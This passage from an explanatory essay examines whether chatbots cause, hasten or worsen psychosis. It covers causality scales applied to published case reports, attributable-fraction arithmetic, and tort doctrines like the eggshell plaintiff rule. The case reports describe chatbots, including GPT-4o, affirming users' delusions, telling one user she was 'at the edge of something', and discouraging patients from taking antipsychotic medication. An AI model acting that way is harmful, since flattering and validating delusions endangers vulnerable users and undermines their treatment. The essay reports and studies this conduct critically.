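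The argument also doesn't distinguish new cases from hastened ones, because both would raise the number of first episodes for the first few years. If the absence of a surge shows that chatbots rarely cause new cases, it equally shows that they rarely hasten cases that would have happened anyway. It would also show that they rarely "kindle" an illness in someone vulnerable, since that means either causing the illness or hastening it. Only worsened cases and changes in the content of delusions would leave the number of first episodes unchanged.

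There could still have been a surge. Myran's study of schizophrenia in Ontario ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the Vanderbilt and Danish researchers counted notes about chatbots, not first episodes in the whole population. Few cases are known partly because people are seldom asked about their chatbot use.

### Relief and averted crises

An unchanged rate of psychosis could also conceal harm to some people and help for others. Some users report that chatbots make them happier or reduce their suicidal thoughts, according to Dohnány and colleagues. In the Danish records, chatbots may have harmed 38 patients, while 32 had used them in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness. These counts can't be compared to see whether harm or help was more common, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record a delusion about ChatGPT than a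 pleasant conversation with it.

Controlled trials give better evidence of benefit, though not for psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Some other studies compare chatbots with a waiting list, so they show that chatbots are better than no treatment, but not that they are as good as a therapist. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was not impressed by the trials so far.

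These results also don't carry over easily to the product the hypothetical man was using. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that chatbots built for treatment include simple programs that follow a decision tree. These programs can give only prepared answers, so they will not tell a user that he is the chosen one.

Chatbots might do the most good in the months before psychosis begins. Sterna and colleagues cite research in which psychotherapy at this stage substantially reduced the number of people who became psychotic. A chatbot that recognized the signs in the first week and persuaded a user to see a doctor could therefore prevent or delay the illness. Some models now give suitable advice in tests, but we don't know whether frightened and suspicious people follow it.

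### What remains to be tested

If chatbots cause psychosis in people who would not otherwise have developed it, the share of people who ever become psychotic should rise. No study has tested this, and none could have yet. A man who was 23 when ChatGPT appeared is now 26 or 27, so if he fell ill then, three years early, he has only just reached the age at which he would have fallen ill anyway.

If chatbots hasten psychosis, people should develop it younger. At Vanderbilt, the median age of patients with AI psychosis was 27.5, compared with 36.5 for those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. But patients who used AI for tasks such as finding recipes had a median age of 29, so most of that gap is probably because chatbot users are young.

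Under reverse causation, early symptoms lead to heavier chatbot use. Buck and Maheux found that symptoms and heavier use occurred together but could not establish which came first. Researchers have properly tested only the first half of the worsened-case hypothesis, that chatbots affirm delusions, and found that many do.

To find out whether affirming replies come before or after a rise in conviction, researchers could recruit young people without symptoms, collect their chat logs, and ask about unusual beliefs every month. They could learn a lot about symptoms this way, but little about illness unless the study were very large. At Ontario's rate, about 35 of 10,000 people followed for five years would have a first episode, and perhaps five of those 35 would be people who use chatbots several times a day. Recruiting people at high risk would produce more cases, though the results might not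 apply to everyone else.

A randomized comparison between a company's usual replies and safer ones would be more convincing, and Østergaard recommends controlled experiments of roughly this kind, but the trial would have to be very large. Suppose the usual replies add 1 case in 10,000 a year to Ontario's rate and the safer replies add none. A trial with the standard 80% chance of detecting the difference would need more than a million people in each group. For an effect of 1 in 100,000, it would need more than a hundred million.

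Only the largest companies have that many users, and they don't have their users' diagnoses. A trial would have to link chats to the diagnoses in national health registers with users' consent, which would be hardest to get from people who already suspect that someone is watching them. It would also have to follow users into their thirties to tell additional cases from ones that would have developed later anyway.

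## Judging whether the system caused one person's crisis

Even a trial with a million people in each group would show only how many more people fell ill with the usual replies, not which people fell ill because of them. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that we can observe a person at a given time with an exposure or without it, but not both. He allows a few exceptions, such as a bullet in a dead man's body that matches a particular gun. Even then, a pathologist has to rule out that the man died of heart failure at the moment the gun was fired.

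Psychiatrists have no physical evidence that a chatbot caused a delusion, so they have to work from circumstantial evidence. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, which is true if "established" means proved. But a doctor still has to decide what to tell a patient about using the chatbot again, and some explanations of a case are much better than others.

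### Putting the events in order

The first step is to date the earliest symptoms using evidence from outside the chats. A log starts only when the person begins typing, so if illness led him to the chatbot, the illness will seem to have started with the chats. Messages to friends, missed shifts, odd spending and the family's memories may all point to an earlier date. If the invented man's flatmate noticed him muttering about a mission weeks before the chats, the chats did not start his illness, although they could still have turned a mild illness into a serious one.

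The date when heavy use began comes next, and it may be much later than the first use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the university about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events is fairly clear. A 19-year-old believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. It is therefore unlikely to have started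 his psychosis, but may well have prolonged it. He improved over about three months after his doctors switched him to injections, which he could not skip at home. However, he was also using the chatbot less by then, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that he might have skipped doses anyway because he did not think he was ill.

The third step is to list the other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with mania and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, starting three months before her arrival. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, had gone a week without sleep, and regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. She later had a depressive episode, and her diagnosis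 was bipolar disorder.

Some items on such a list may be effects of the chatbot rather than rival causes. The girl said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If that caused her insomnia, then the insomnia was one of the ways the chatbot harmed her, and an assessor who counts it as a separate cause will understate the chatbot's effect.

The fourth step is to use the logs to trace where each part of the delusion came from. For each idea, the reader notes who mentioned it first, whether the other side encouraged or challenged it, and whether the person became more certain afterwards. Blaming whoever mentioned an idea first can be misleading. A man may suggest half-jokingly that he is the chosen one and come to believe it only after the chatbot has agreed with him a hundred times. A chatbot may also supply a new idea to someone who would have found another within days,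 in which case it changed only the content of his delusion.

The last step is to check what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot and when they started again. Recovery after stopping is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the crisis if the person also went into hospital, started medication and slept properly for the first time in a week, as usually happens.

### Scales for suspected drug reactions

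Doctors have long had the same difficulty with medicines. A patient who develops a rash after taking a new drug may be reacting to the drug, to the illness or to something else. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) presents a scale of ten questions for such cases. Answers add or subtract points, and "do not know" scores zero. A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one.

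The scale made raters much more consistent. When six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 cases, any two of them chose the same category in 41% to 57% of cases without the scale and 83% to 92% with it. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether something else could have caused the reaction, which is also the hardest question about a psychosis. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree and all be wrong. Later users have not always agreed as often. LiverTox, an American government reference on liver injury from drugs, cites a study in which two reviewers using the scale agreed on only 45% of 225 cases.

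The other common method is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. It has no points. Raters weigh the whole case and choose one of six categories, which *Evaluation of Adverse Drug Reaction Profile* defines:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, and neither disease nor other drugs could explain the event.
- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, and other explanations are unlikely.
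- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a connection improbable.
- **Conditional:** a proper assessment needs more data.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it.

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four specialists judge 48 hospital cases. Two of the four used the WHO-UMC system on each case, and they agreed exactly on 34 of the 48. One specialist tended towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". A single expert's verdict on a chatbot case may therefore depend partly on which expert gave it.

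### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o for everyday tasks, but also to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

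She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother. It told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Several hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

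The idea about her brother seems to have been her own. She also told the chatbot to use "magical realism energy", and it did warn her that it could never replace him. But it then gave her reasons to keep looking, and Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped form the delusion and was not merely its subject. The logs support that conclusion, but they can't show whether a grieving woman on stimulants would have reached the same belief without a chatbot after a second sleepless night.

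Three months after she went back to ChatGPT, she relapsed and again believed that she was in contact with her brother. But her psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate and the antidepressant, and she had just lost sleep while travelling by air. Each of these changes could have made a relapse more likely, so the relapse does not settle whether ChatGPT was the cause.

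By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, a newer model that she found much harder to manipulate, and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues see this as some support for the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. It is weak support, because a person who has already had a delusion may need much less encouragement to have it again.

The table applies Naranjo's scale to her first episode and uses her relapse to assess what happened when exposure resumed. It scores the chatbot and the methylphenidate separately, as the instructions recommend when there are several possible causes.

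| Question | Yes | No | Chatbot | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 or +2 | 0 or +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
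| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had a similar exposure done this before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **2 or 4** | **3 or 5** |

The third question scores zero because an improvement that followed treatment of the illness earns no point under the instructions. The score on the fourth depends on whether the rater thinks the relapse was clear enough to count. The chatbot is a "possible" cause either way, while the stimulant is "possible" or "probable" depending on that judgment.

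Under the scale's rules, the suspect with the highest score is the most likely cause, so methylphenidate ranks first by one point. That margin is too small to identify the cause, and methylphenidate gets the extra point only because doctors have studied stimulants for longer. She had presumably also taken it for some time without becoming psychotic, which is evidence against it being the cause, but the scale has no question about that.

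### What would have to change for a chatbot

Several of the scale's questions need rewriting before anyone uses it on chatbots. For the question about a toxic level in the blood, a reader can instead count how often the chatbot affirmed the delusion, and a high count could earn the point. The question about dose needs more care, because a more deluded user draws more affirmation from an agreeable chatbot.

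For the placebo question, the natural equivalent of a placebo is a chatbot that talks just as much but does not affirm delusions. If the suspected exposure is using any chatbot, Ms. A's relapse on GPT-5 is a return of the reaction when exposure resumed, and scores +2. If the suspected exposure is a chatbot that affirms delusions, GPT-5 was closer to a placebo, and the same relapse scores −1. With a point for the affirming replies in her logs, her total is 5 ("probable") on the first reading and 2 ("possible") on the second. An assessor therefore has to decide which exposure is suspected before scoring the case.

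Assessments of AI systems should keep LiverTox's instruction not to count a susceptibility factor as an alternative cause. The brother's schizophrenia made the invented man more vulnerable to psychosis, but it would not have made him psychotic in March without the chats. His bad sleep is harder to classify, because it might have been enough to cause the psychosis on its own.

Neither method can distinguish a new case from a hastened one. Both grade how confident a rater should be that the drug produced the reaction. People rarely ask whether a rash would have appeared three years later anyway, but for a psychosis, the rater has to judge that question separately.

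### When a stronger rival came first

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose crisis had a much stronger rival cause than Ms. A's did. He was in his 30s and had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and became convinced that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

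The transcript he gave his doctors begins after he took the drugs. GPT-4o wrote that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and that his brain was "finally unboxed". It also advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but Shah and Morrin judge that it strongly supported his grandiose beliefs overall. They still think the drugs were the likelier cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

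The chatbot's replies to him were at least as bad as those Ms. A received, so a reader who saw only the two logs might well blame the chatbot more for his illness than for hers. The logs would not show that he took a large dose of drugs just before his symptoms began, which is the difference between the cases. Yet both would probably be "possible" under the WHO-UMC definitions, since something else could explain each of them, so that category is too broad to be of much use here.

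The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice as a reason for refusing the drug. An assessor could reasonably find that the chatbot probably did not cause the mania but probably did delay its treatment. It therefore helps to ask separately about the onset, severity and treatment of an illness. Even the delay may have mattered little, because he accepted olanzapine once he was on the ward and later continued to recover after stopping it.

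### Hindsight and missing messages

Anyone who reads a log after a crisis already knows how it ended. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, can make strange messages look like warnings and friendly replies look like causes. Suppose a chatbot had told nine in ten people who became psychotic that they were not crazy. This would be weak evidence that the reassurance contributed to their psychosis if nine in ten heavy users who stayed well had been told the same thing.

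One remedy is to show raters the log only up to a certain day, mixed in with logs from people who stayed well, and ask them to predict who fell ill. If they can't, they should be less confident when they explain the crisis afterwards.

Patients' own explanations are subject to hindsight too. Shah and Morrin's patient later called his episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", which they treat as additional support for their interpretation. But by then his hospital care plan had banned ChatGPT and staff had taught him about the limits of health information from AI. His opinion was no longer independent of the staff's, though he may have been right about the chatbot.

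A partial log can mislead even if every word in it is genuine. Someone who blamed the chatbot for Ms. A's illness could publish only the line about being at the edge of something, while a defender could publish only the warning that it could never replace her brother. Shah and Morrin had the full log of one conversation and found no sign that their patient had asked for supportive replies, but they point out that he might have asked in a separate chat.

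Treatment can also destroy evidence. The 19-year-old's safety plan included deleting his chat history and switching off the chatbot's memory. That was sensible care, but it would make it much harder to check later what the chatbot had told him. An assessor should ask for the complete account history (including deleted chats, if the company still has them), the user's standing instructions, the chatbot's saved memories, message times and the model version. If either side provides only extracts, the assessor should ask who chose them.

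### Relative risk and the doubling test

When the details of a case don't decide it, experts often turn to studies of populations. The relative risk, or RR, is the risk of an illness among exposed people over a stated period, divided by the risk among similar people without the exposure. If 12 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 10 in 1,000 others do, the RR is 1.2. Two of the 12 exposed cases are then more than we would expect without the exposure. As with the attributable shares for cannabis, but with everyone exposed, the formula for that share is

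(RR − 1) / RR

which here is 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%.

Some courts have treated this share as the probability that the exposure caused a particular claimant's illness. A civil claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, and the share exceeds 50% whenever the RR is above 2. This is the "doubling of risk" test. The legal blog Tortini (2011) quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that an RR above 2 would satisfy the claimant's burden of proof.

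The test takes a number about a group and applies it to one member. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes epidemiology as the study of whether a population's exposure is associated with a change in disease. The group's number can be badly wrong for a claimant who differs from the people studied. Someone with Ms. A's sleep loss and prescriptions, for example, would differ from most chatbot users.

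The formula has a second problem, even when the claimant is typical. It gives only a lower limit on the probability of causation, according to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer. An RR above 2 can support a claimant, but an RR below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause.

### Why the formula can be too low

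Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, proved that the formula can understate causation when an exposure hastens illness. The proof is short. Choose a date, and divide the exposed people who have fallen ill by then into three groups:

- *U* people would have fallen ill at the same time anyway.
- *H* people would have fallen ill later, but still before the chosen date.
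- *N* people would not have fallen ill by that date.

The exposed group has *U* + *H* + *N* cases. Without the exposure it would have had *U* + *H*, assuming that the exposure never delays or prevents the illness. Therefore

RR = (*U* + *H* + *N*) / (*U* + *H*)

and

(RR − 1) / RR = *N* / (*U* + *H* + *N*)

This is the excess fraction, the share of exposed cases above the number expected by that date. But the exposure also played a part in the illness of the *H* people. The probability that it did so for an exposed case chosen at random is the etiologic fraction:

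(*H* + *N*) / (*U* + *H* + *N*)

The formula leaves *H* out of the numerator, so its result is too low whenever the exposure has hastened any case within the period. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes etiologic cases from excess cases. Without the exposure, etiologic cases would not have fallen ill when they did, and excess cases would not have fallen ill at all by the end of the study.

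The gap between the two fractions can be very large. Suppose that 30 people in a group of 1,000 are going to fall ill over the next 30 years, one at the end of each year. An exposure today makes each of them fall ill two years earlier, except the first, who can lose only one year. The first two people therefore fall ill immediately.

| Years since exposure | Cases without it | Cases with it | RR | Excess fraction | Etiologic fraction |
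|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 29% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 17% | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 9% | 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

The exposure hastened all of these illnesses. Yet a court that used the doubling test would find for the claimants if the study lasted one year and against them if it lasted ten. After 30 years, the company could truthfully say that its product had added no cases.

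The etiologic fraction has its own weakness, because it ignores how much time people lost. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, so he counts fully towards the etiologic fraction, just like a soldier who lost 70 years of life.

"Caused" is also slightly ambiguous here. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes cases that the exposure sped up from cases in which the exposure was the actual cause. The two differ when a backup cause is ready, as with the flatmate's rival chatbot.

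### Different histories behind the same figures

The 100% in the last column of the table comes from an assumption that no study could have confirmed. The exposure could instead affect only two of the 30 people, the ones due to fall ill in years 29 and 30, and make both ill immediately. The other 28 would fall ill exactly when they would have anyway, and the number of cases in every year would be the same as under the original assumption.

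Someone who falls ill in year ten has lost two years to the exposure in the first history and none in the second. Someone who falls ill on the first day has lost at most two years in the first history but 29 or 30 in the second. A larger study would not show which history is true, because both would still produce identical records.

Researchers can still measure the group's total loss, which is 59 healthy years in both histories, or about two for each person who falls ill. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) shows that, for deaths in general, a study can estimate the total years of life lost if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the exposure never prolongs life. But the study can't estimate the years lost by people who died at a particular age without untestable assumptions, and a claimant is always someone who fell ill at a particular age.

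Lawyers have proposed getting round this by calculating the RR within separate periods after exposure. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) uses this argument to criticize an earlier edition of the judges' manual for treating hastened disease as an exception to the doubling test. In the example, the RR of 3 in the first year does reveal that something happened early. But from the second year to the 28th there is one case a year with or without the exposure, so the RR is about 1, even if the exposure hastened every one of those cases. In the last two years the exposure would even appear to protect people, because everyone who was going to fall ill has already done so.

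### Putting a range on the invented case

The same difficulty affects the 60% and the three years assumed for the invented man. Suppose researchers could follow 2,000 men for life, each with a brother who has schizophrenia. Half use an affirming chatbot heavily at 23, half never do, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Among the men who don't use it, 60 fall ill, all at 26. Among those who do, 100 fall ill at 23 and another 60 at 26.

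The invented man is one of the 100. Nobody in the study fell ill at 23 without the chatbot, so it played a part in his illness. But the study does not show whether he would have been one of the 60 who fell ill at 26. The answer depends on which men the chats affect, and at least three assumptions about that fit the figures.

| Which men the chats make ill at 23 | How many of the 100 would have fallen ill at 26 | Average loss per man, in good years |
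|---|---|---|
| Only men who would otherwise have stayed well | 0 | 20.5 |
| Men at random, whether or not they were going to fall ill | 6 | 19.4 |
| The men who were going to fall ill first, then the next most vulnerable | 60 | 9.2 |

On the first assumption, the 60 users who fell ill at 26 would have done so anyway. On the last, the chats made 60 men ill at 23 instead of 26, made 40 others ill at 23, and later made another 60 ill who would otherwise have stayed well. The losses are based on the earlier figures of 1.7 good years for a man whose illness came three years early and 20.5 for one who would never have been ill.

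The assumed 60% is therefore the highest figure that even this ideal study would allow, and the one most favourable to the company. It holds only if the chats didn't change the order in which the men would have fallen ill. The three-year figure would depend on the same assumption if the men who didn't use the chatbot fell ill at many different ages, as they would in real life.

An expert should report the whole range and what it depends on, because a single figure such as "17% likely" would hide the uncertainty. For the invented man, the expert might put the chance that he would have fallen ill anyway at between zero and 60%, and his expected loss at between 9 and 20 good years. The estimate should also allow for doubt about whether chatbots can cause such a crisis at all. If the expert thinks there is only an even chance that they can, the expected loss falls by half, to between about 5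 and 10 years.

Comparing users who fall ill with users who stay well could narrow the range. Those who fall ill should have much more family history and many more early symptoms if chats affect the most vulnerable first, but no more of either if chats affect people at random. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories, which could provide part of this evidence, but they would also need the histories of heavy users who stayed well. Most of the Vanderbilt patients had psychiatric histories, which fits the idea that chats affect the most vulnerable first, but patients at a psychiatric service would tend to have such histories even if chats affected people at random.

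## How the law treats injury to someone already vulnerable

Suppose the invented man sues the company, and an expert testifies that the chance he would have fallen ill at 26 anyway was between zero and 60%. The jury must still decide whether the company owes him anything and, if so, name a single sum. Courts have faced this problem for more than a century in cases where people became gravely ill after injuries that would hardly have hurt anyone else.

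### The eggshell plaintiff rule

In 1889 a Wisconsin schoolboy kicked a classmate lightly on the shin. The leg was already diseased from an earlier injury, and the classmate lost the use of it. Wisconsin's highest court held in *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891) that a wrongdoer must pay for all the injury that directly results from the wrong, even if he could not have foreseen it. In the English case *Dulieu v. White* (1901), a pregnant woman sued after a horse-drawn van crashed into the pub where she was serving and the shock made her ill. The judge remarked that a careless driver is not excused because his victim had an unusually thin skull.

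Under the eggshell plaintiff rule, also called the thin skull rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. California's standard jury instruction on the rule, *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires jurors to award full compensation even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury.

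The rule applies only after the claimant has proved a wrong. The kick in *Vosburg* was wrongful because the teacher had already called the class to order. The judges suggested that the same kick might not have been wrongful during a playground game. The hypothetical man's vulnerability does not make a reasonable product wrongful, so he would first have to show, for example, that the company was careless in releasing a chatbot that affirms delusions. A user whose crisis began when he imagined a coded message in a chatbot's soup recipe would get nothing, however badly he suffered, because providing an ordinary recipe is not wrongful.

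German judges adopted a similar rule. In *RGZ 155, 37* (1937), the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, considered the case of a woman with a nervous predisposition who had become ill after an accident. A lower court had counted her nervous disturbances only up to July 1933, because it accepted an expert's view that her predisposition was at the root of them. The Reichsgericht called this a legal error and held that someone who wrongfully injures a person in weak health has no right to be treated as if the victim had been healthy. The cut-off would have been easier to defend if the expert had said that she would have been just as ill by that date without the accident.

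### Two people who became psychotic after minor collisions

In September 1964 a Hertz rental car crossed a double yellow line in New York State and hit the car carrying 14-year-old Cynthia Steinhauser and her parents. Nobody was physically injured, but within minutes Cynthia was glassy-eyed and agitated. Over the following days she came to believe that knives and bullets were coming through the windows. She assaulted her parents and attempted suicide. Doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, and she was in hospital for months in 1964 and again from 1966 to 1968.

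Her psychiatrist testified that she had a "prepsychotic" personality but might have led a normal life, and that the accident was the precipitating cause of her illness. Another psychiatrist who had treated her called the accident the last straw. The defendants' expert thought she was already schizophrenic before the accident, based mostly on a history that included a depression after the sale of a horse she loved.

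The trial judge insisted that the plaintiff's lawyer choose between arguing that she had been perfectly normal and the accident gave her schizophrenia, and arguing that she already had schizophrenia and the accident only aggravated it. "There is no inbetween position," he said. After several hours, the jury asked whether it had to find for her if the accident was the precipitating factor but not the cause. The judge reread his earlier instructions, and ten minutes later the jury found for the defendants.

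In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corporation* (1970), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court applying New York law, ordered a new trial for a girl who had developed schizophrenia after a car accident. The jury had asked whether it must find for her if the accident precipitated the illness but did not cause it. Judge Friendly wrote that this question went to the real issue, and that on the medical evidence she had been neither perfectly normal nor schizophrenic before the accident. He relied on *McCahill* (1911), in which a taxi broke a man's thigh and he died in hospital two days later of delirium tremens. The doctor said that the injury had "precipitated" the attack, meaning "hurried up", and New York's highest court allowed the claim.

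McCahill's doctor described an illness that the accident had hastened. Steinhauser's psychiatrist thought that she might never have fallen ill without the accident, which would make her illness a new one. The court treated the two cases alike when it decided whether the defendants could be liable, because New York law allows liability for precipitating an illness of either kind.

The difference affects how much the defendants owe. Friendly thought the evidence suggested that Steinhauser had been "a good prospect" for schizophrenia, and he allowed the defendants to explore, at the new trial, the probability that she would have developed it anyway. A high probability would reduce her damages but would not defeat her claim. He admitted that psychiatrists might find it impossible to predict her future without the accident, but thought the problem one for which "a jury is ideally suited". A jury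 can choose a figure when somebody has to, but it is hard to believe that it is ideally suited to the problem, since even a lifelong study of 2,000 men could not settle the same question about the invented man.

Bartolone was a 48-year-old carpenter who lived alone in one room and spent about four hours a day bodybuilding. He had lost his mother and sister to cancer, was afraid of doctors and relied on his strength to feel in control of his life. In 1976 a four-car collision in Niagara Falls gave him whiplash and a strained back. He came to believe that his body was deteriorating, stopped washing, heard voices and never recovered. His medical experts agreed that the accident had made an existing schizophrenic illness worse. The defendants' expert, who had never seen him, said that the accident had not made his illness worse and that Bartolone was trying to make money.

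The jury awarded Bartolone $500,000. The trial judge could not believe that such a minor accident had caused a total breakdown, and ordered a new trial unless he accepted $30,000. In *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984), five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously restored the $500,000. They held that a defendant is liable for an accident that aggravates a dormant illness, and that the defendants could not avoid paying by arguing that Bartolone's condition might have occurred anyway. They did not consider whether that possibility should reduce the award, a reduction Friendly would have allowed.

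Both cases were simpler than a chatbot case in one respect. Steinhauser's illness can't have made another driver cross the line, but the hypothetical man's early symptoms could have led him to spend his nights talking to a chatbot. A defendant in his case could accept everything these courts said about precipitating causes and still argue that the psychosis caused the chats.

### Illness that was coming anyway

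The crumbling skull rule limits the eggshell plaintiff rule. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* explains that if someone already has an unstable condition, the defendant pays for the additional damage but not for effects the person would have experienced anyway. The leading case is *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), in which the Supreme Court of Canada called the name an awkward label for a simple idea, in a passage quoted in Alexi's *What is the "crumbling skull" doctrine?*

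Athey suffered a herniated disc in his back after car accidents caused by other people's negligence. According to the headnote in Medical Law Reports' *Athey v Leonati* (1999), the negligence was only a minor contributing factor, but the defendants were liable for the full loss. Under *Athey*, courts reduce an award if there was a "measurable risk" that the claimant would have suffered the same loss without the negligence, according to a later Canadian judgment on Alexi, a legal research site.

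It is easy to confuse a minor cause with a loss that would have happened anyway. Suppose an expert says that the chats were a quarter of the reason for the hypothetical man's psychosis, and that his family history and bad sleep were the rest. If all three were necessary, he would have been well without the chats, and the company owes him full damages. If the expert instead means that there was a 25% chance of the same psychosis at the same time without the chats, the company owes him less. Since "a quarter" could mean either in court, a lawyer should ask the expert which is meant.

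The most extreme American example is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* (1932). A power company ran wires over a bridge where it had reason to know that boys climbed. A 14-year-old sitting on a girder about 19 feet up lost his balance, grabbed a wire to save himself and died of the shock. The court held that the company could owe a duty of care even to a boy who had no right to be there, and it let the claim go to a jury. According to Casebriefs' summary of the case, the jury had to decide what damages were due for killing a boy who would have died or suffered serious injury anyway. The wire shortened his life by perhaps a second if the fall would have killed him, but if he would have survived with a disability, he lost the rest of that life.

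Dillon was already falling when he touched the wire, so the threat to him was visible and nearly certain. The hypothetical man was well at 23, apart from his bad sleep, and the evidence that he was already headed for harm is his brother's diagnosis and some statistics. A court should require much better evidence before it treats him like Dillon.

American jury instructions often depend on whether the claimant was already ill. California's CACI 3927, the companion to the instruction on susceptible plaintiffs, allows no damages for a condition the claimant already had, only for whatever the wrong added to it. New Mexico's instruction, NMOneSource's *Aggravation of preexisting condition*, likewise allows damages only for the aggravation. The New Jersey Courts' *Aggravation of the Preexisting Disability* (1997) has different rules for conditions that were already causing symptoms and conditions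 that were not.

This distinction is hard to apply to an illness that develops slowly. If the man's bad sleep was an early symptom, he was already ill and the company pays only for making him worse. If it was ordinary insomnia, he was merely susceptible and the company pays for all the damage it caused. Even then, the company could argue that it did not cause the years of illness after age 26, so the instruction on susceptible plaintiffs does not by itself guarantee him full damages.

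### What the invented man would receive

Suppose the illness costs him $50,000 a year in care and lost earnings for 20 years, starting at age 23. To keep the arithmetic simple, a dollar in the last year counts as much as a dollar in the first.

The chats certainly cost him the first three years, because he would have been well until 26. They cost him the other 17 only if he would have stayed well after that. If *p* is the chance that he would have, the weighted award is

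award = $50,000 × (3 + 17 × *p*)

| What the company pays for | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The whole illness | 20 × $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the three years by which the illness came early | 3 × $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Three years in full, and 17 years weighted by a 40% chance of staying well | $150,000 + 0.4 × 17 × $50,000 | $490,000 |

*Bartolone* points towards awarding the full $1,000,000. *Athey* leads to the weighted award, and *Steinhauser* probably does too, since Friendly wanted the jury to consider a probability. A court that treated anything more likely than not as certain would award $150,000, because it would count a 60% chance of falling ill anyway as 100%.

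Treating probabilities as certainties makes the award depend far too much on small differences in the evidence. If the chance that he would have stayed well rose from 49% to 51%, his award would jump from $150,000 to $1,000,000, whereas an award weighted by probability would rise by $17,000.

The award also depends on what the company did wrong. If its wrong was to let the chatbot affirm delusions, the right comparison is with the same chatbot giving safer replies. On the earlier figures, safer replies would have delayed the illness in 48 of the 100 men and prevented it in 32. The weighted award is then 0.48 × $150,000 + 0.32 × $1,000,000, or $392,000. This is $98,000 lower than before because it excludes the harm he would have suffered anyway from sitting up all night with the safer chatbot.

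### Who must prove what would have happened

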